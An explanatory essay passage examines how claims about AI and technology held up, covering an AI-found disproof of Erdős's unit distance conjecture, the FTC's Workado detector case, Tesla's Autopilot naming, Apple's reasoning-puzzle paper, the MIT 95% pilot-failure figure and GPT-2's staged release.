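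Mathematicians can treat Erdős's grid as a set of numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős stayed within this number system and brought in more and more primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain that people had missed this approach because the most natural way to generalise the grid gives the same result as Erdős's, so there seemed to be no reason to try other number systems. Most experts also believed the conjecture and had been trying to prove it.

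In May, OpenAI released much more evidence than it had in October. Along with the proof, it published an abridged record of the model's reasoning and a paper by Alon and colleagues, in which nine outside mathematicians gave a shorter version of the argument and their opinions of it. This time, the proof was also checked before the announcement. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked it inside OpenAI and asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check it too. Sellke had taken part in the October announcement, and Bloom, who had corrected that announcement, was one of the nine outside mathematicians.

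The nine were impressed but careful. Timothy Gowers would have recommended the proof to a leading journal "without any hesitation". He had first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to hear that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the same experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking, though they had no particular reason to. Even Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

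OpenAI had asked the mathematicians for these opinions, which might have affected how important they said the result was. It can't affect whether the proof is correct, and any number theorist can check that by reading it. Later work also supports the method. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures.

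Checking a proof doesn't show that it is new. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of another Erdős problem and said he believed it was the first such problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Its system had solved four and found old solutions to nine more, so about two thirds of its successes were existing solutions. The unit distance result was less likely to repeat existing work, because so many mathematicians had worked on the problem that someone would almost certainly have known about an earlier counterexample.

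### A detector tested on the wrong kind of text

Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company lacked good evidence for this figure. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the tool's model had learned to classify academic writing, while customers submitted marketing text. On non-academic text written by AI, it was right about 53% of the time.

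Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the complaint as further alleging that the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, although Workado's website mentioned blogs and Wikipedia. Workado also allegedly neither built the model nor tested whether it was equally accurate on the kind of text its customers submitted. If so, the 98% figure could have been roughly right for scholarly abstracts and still have badly misled almost everyone who bought the tool.

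An error of this size could have harmed people who had never heard of Workado, because an editor who believed the advertisement might accuse a freelance writer of cheating on almost no evidence. Suppose one text in ten is written by AI, and the detector is equally accurate on human and AI writing. If it is 98% accurate, a text it flags has an 84% chance of being AI-written. If it is 53% accurate, the chance is 11%, barely above the 10% chance before the test.

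The FTC's own summary of the case may also understate the tool's usefulness. The head of its consumer protection bureau said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is right if 53% was the tool's accuracy on a balanced mix of human and AI writing, and the FTC's press release describes it as the accuracy on "general-purpose content". But the legal analysis gives 53% as the success rate on AI-written text alone. In that case, the tool could be far more useful than a coin toss if it almost never flagged human writing.

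Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's final order bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The proposed order also required it to describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

### What drivers inferred from "Autopilot"

In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that Tesla had misled customers by calling its driver-assistance features "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) quotes Tesla's claim that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published this claim or when the DMV ruled.

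A judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot and Full Self-Driving deceptively, and wrote that the California DMV did not need evidence that an advertisement had deceived anyone, according to the news report *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*. Tesla later said that no customer had come forward to report a problem. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) records that Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licences. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that the company also sued to overturn the finding.

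The DMV's decision is therefore weak evidence of what drivers believed. A 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers, reported in *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), provides better evidence. Interviewers gave each driver two of five system names, chosen at random, and asked whether various activities would be safe while each system was on. For every activity, drivers were most likely to say yes when the name was Autopilot. For example, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*).

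Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent Tesla owners' views. That would be a good objection to an estimate of how owners drive, but advertisements also reach people who have never driven a Tesla. A bigger problem is that many respondents had presumably heard of Autopilot, so their answers could reflect its reputation as well as its name.

The survey may also have found underestimation. One of the other names was Super Cruise, a Cadillac system that, unlike Autopilot, allowed hands-free driving in the right conditions. At most a third of drivers thought hands-free driving with it would be safe.

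The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) used two invented system names to keep brand reputation from affecting the results. Researchers trained 90 drivers to use the same Cadillac with its branding hidden. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised what the system could do, and half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials were accurate and included all the important safety information.

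The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that the system could respond to a construction worker in the road or a vehicle drifting in from the side, although the materials explicitly stated that it could not. On a 31-mile drive, they also spent more time with their hands off the wheel and were more likely to take at least five seconds to react when the system unexpectedly switched itself off. The slow reactions are a clearer sign of overconfidence than the time spent with hands off the wheel, because the car was built for hands-free driving.

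The researchers changed the name and the emphasis together, so nobody can tell how much the name contributed. Many of the differences in belief lasted through the drive and some grew, perhaps because an uneventful trip on a main road seldom shows what a system can't handle.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reported that virtually all drivers in both groups knew they still had to pay attention. Their mistakes were about which hazards the system could handle. Tesla has renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The new name reminds drivers to pay attention, which most of them probably already know they must do, but it doesn't identify the hazards they should watch for.

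Buyers who sued Tesla had to meet a different standard of proof from the DMV's. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that in October 2026 an appeals court stopped them from suing as a group because they had not shown that they all saw the same statement on Tesla's website. The ruling was about whether they could sue together, not whether the statement was true.

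### Apple's puzzles

Claims about what AI can't do also lose their conditions as they spread. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, used four kinds of puzzle to test models that reason at length before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each puzzle could be made harder one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

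On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues called the failure a "complete accuracy collapse" and concluded that the models lacked problem-solving abilities that carry over to new cases.

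Newspapers including The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered Apple's reasoning paper, and critics of AI treated it as conclusive. Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought the paper's title attracted people who already saw language models as "over-hyped junk".

One of the four puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, had a serious fault. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The Apple researchers had included such cases and counted them as failures. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person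 boat. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, so the size of the puzzle was not the main difficulty. However, Apple had not tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the models it did test seldom got beyond five correct moves.

The Tower of Hanoi result was sounder, but the word "collapse" may make it sound more mysterious than it is. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a single illegal move makes the answer wrong. The table shows how often a solver would finish without a mistake if it got each move right 99.9% of the time.

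| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically none |

A small, constant error rate can therefore produce a steep fall in scores without any change in how the solver works. Such an error rate doesn't explain everything Shojaee and colleagues found, because the models also wrote less on the hardest puzzles and did no better when given the procedure. Some critics thought the models had run out of space for such long answers. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks.

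Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, pointed out that the models could instantly write a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle. The Decoder reports that he asked why anyone should judge a language model without the tools that chatbots already give it. Tests with and without tools are both useful, as with the two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups, and Apple's test shows whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided.

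*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the most widely shared reply to the Apple paper, argued that the paper's findings mainly reflected the design of its experiments. VentureBeat covered the reply as a rebuttal, though it had not been checked at all. Lawsen then explained that it was a joke, partly written by Claude 4 Opus and full of errors. It still made some good points, including that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible to solve. People who thought the Apple paper unfair to AI had accepted a convenient argument as quickly as those who thought AI overhyped.

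The Apple results remain reasonable evidence that reasoning models in early 2025 made mistakes when they had to write out hundreds of steps, but they were never good evidence that such models could not solve new problems. A model found the unit distance counterexample less than a year later.

### Did 95% of company AI pilots fail?

In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly reported AI projects.

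The group found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools made for a particular business task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% were using such a tool successfully. The 5% is a share of all the organisations, most of which had never run a pilot. Among those that had, one in four succeeded. For general tools such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, which is four in five. The report blurred this difference, and headlines then applied the 95% failure figure to pilots of every kind.

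A project counted as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The figures therefore depend on people's impressions, and a tool that saved staff a little time might have counted as a failure. The sample was also small, and people who attend AI conferences may not be typical.

Many companies probably did have little to show for custom-built tools in early 2025, which would fit the trouble managers report in measuring AI's value. But a pilot can fail because the company's data are untidy or its staff never use the tool. Like METR's trial with 16 developers, the figure described particular tools in particular workplaces, and commentators treated it as a judgment of AI in general.

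### GPT-2 and the charge of marketing

Outsiders can't easily check a developer's claim that a model is too dangerous to release, because they would need the model to test it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, saying people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Critics accused the company of using fear as publicity. OpenAI replied that it was unsure how people would misuse the model and wanted to give others time to prepare. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

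Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. Text from the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and text from the next largest version, which had been public since August, scored 6.72. GPT-2 could write believable text, as OpenAI had said, but by then the company was gaining very little by withholding the largest version.

The lack of known misuse doesn't prove that OpenAI overestimated GPT-2. Spammers may have had cheaper methods, or may have used GPT-2 without anyone noticing. OpenAI had made a claim about what the model could do and a guess about what people would do with it, and only the claim could be tested in an experiment.

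### What the claims that held up had in common

Few of these claims held up well, so any pattern among them is tentative. The unit distance result, GPT-5's literature search and Apple's findings on the Tower of Hanoi each concerned a precisely defined task, and outsiders could examine the evidence or repeat the test. The false or exaggerated versions usually went beyond the evidence. People described a list of problems that one mathematician thought were open as a list of unsolved problems, and accuracy on scholarly abstracts as accuracy on any text.

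Outsiders also need time to check a claim. Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians, thought the unit distance proof was relatively easy to verify because the whole argument fits on a few pages. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Some may contain correct results that nobody believes or errors that nobody finds.

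A correct claim can still mislead people about how often a model succeeds. In Alon and colleagues' paper, Wood warns that one correct proof doesn't show how many times AI has wrongly claimed to have one. OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement was about the one the model solved. In the same month, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Because the team gave both numbers, readers can tell that the agent failed on about 97% of the problems. But mathematicians had been unable to solve some of those problems for decades, and a reader who doesn't know how hard they are could take the failure rate as a sign of a weak system.
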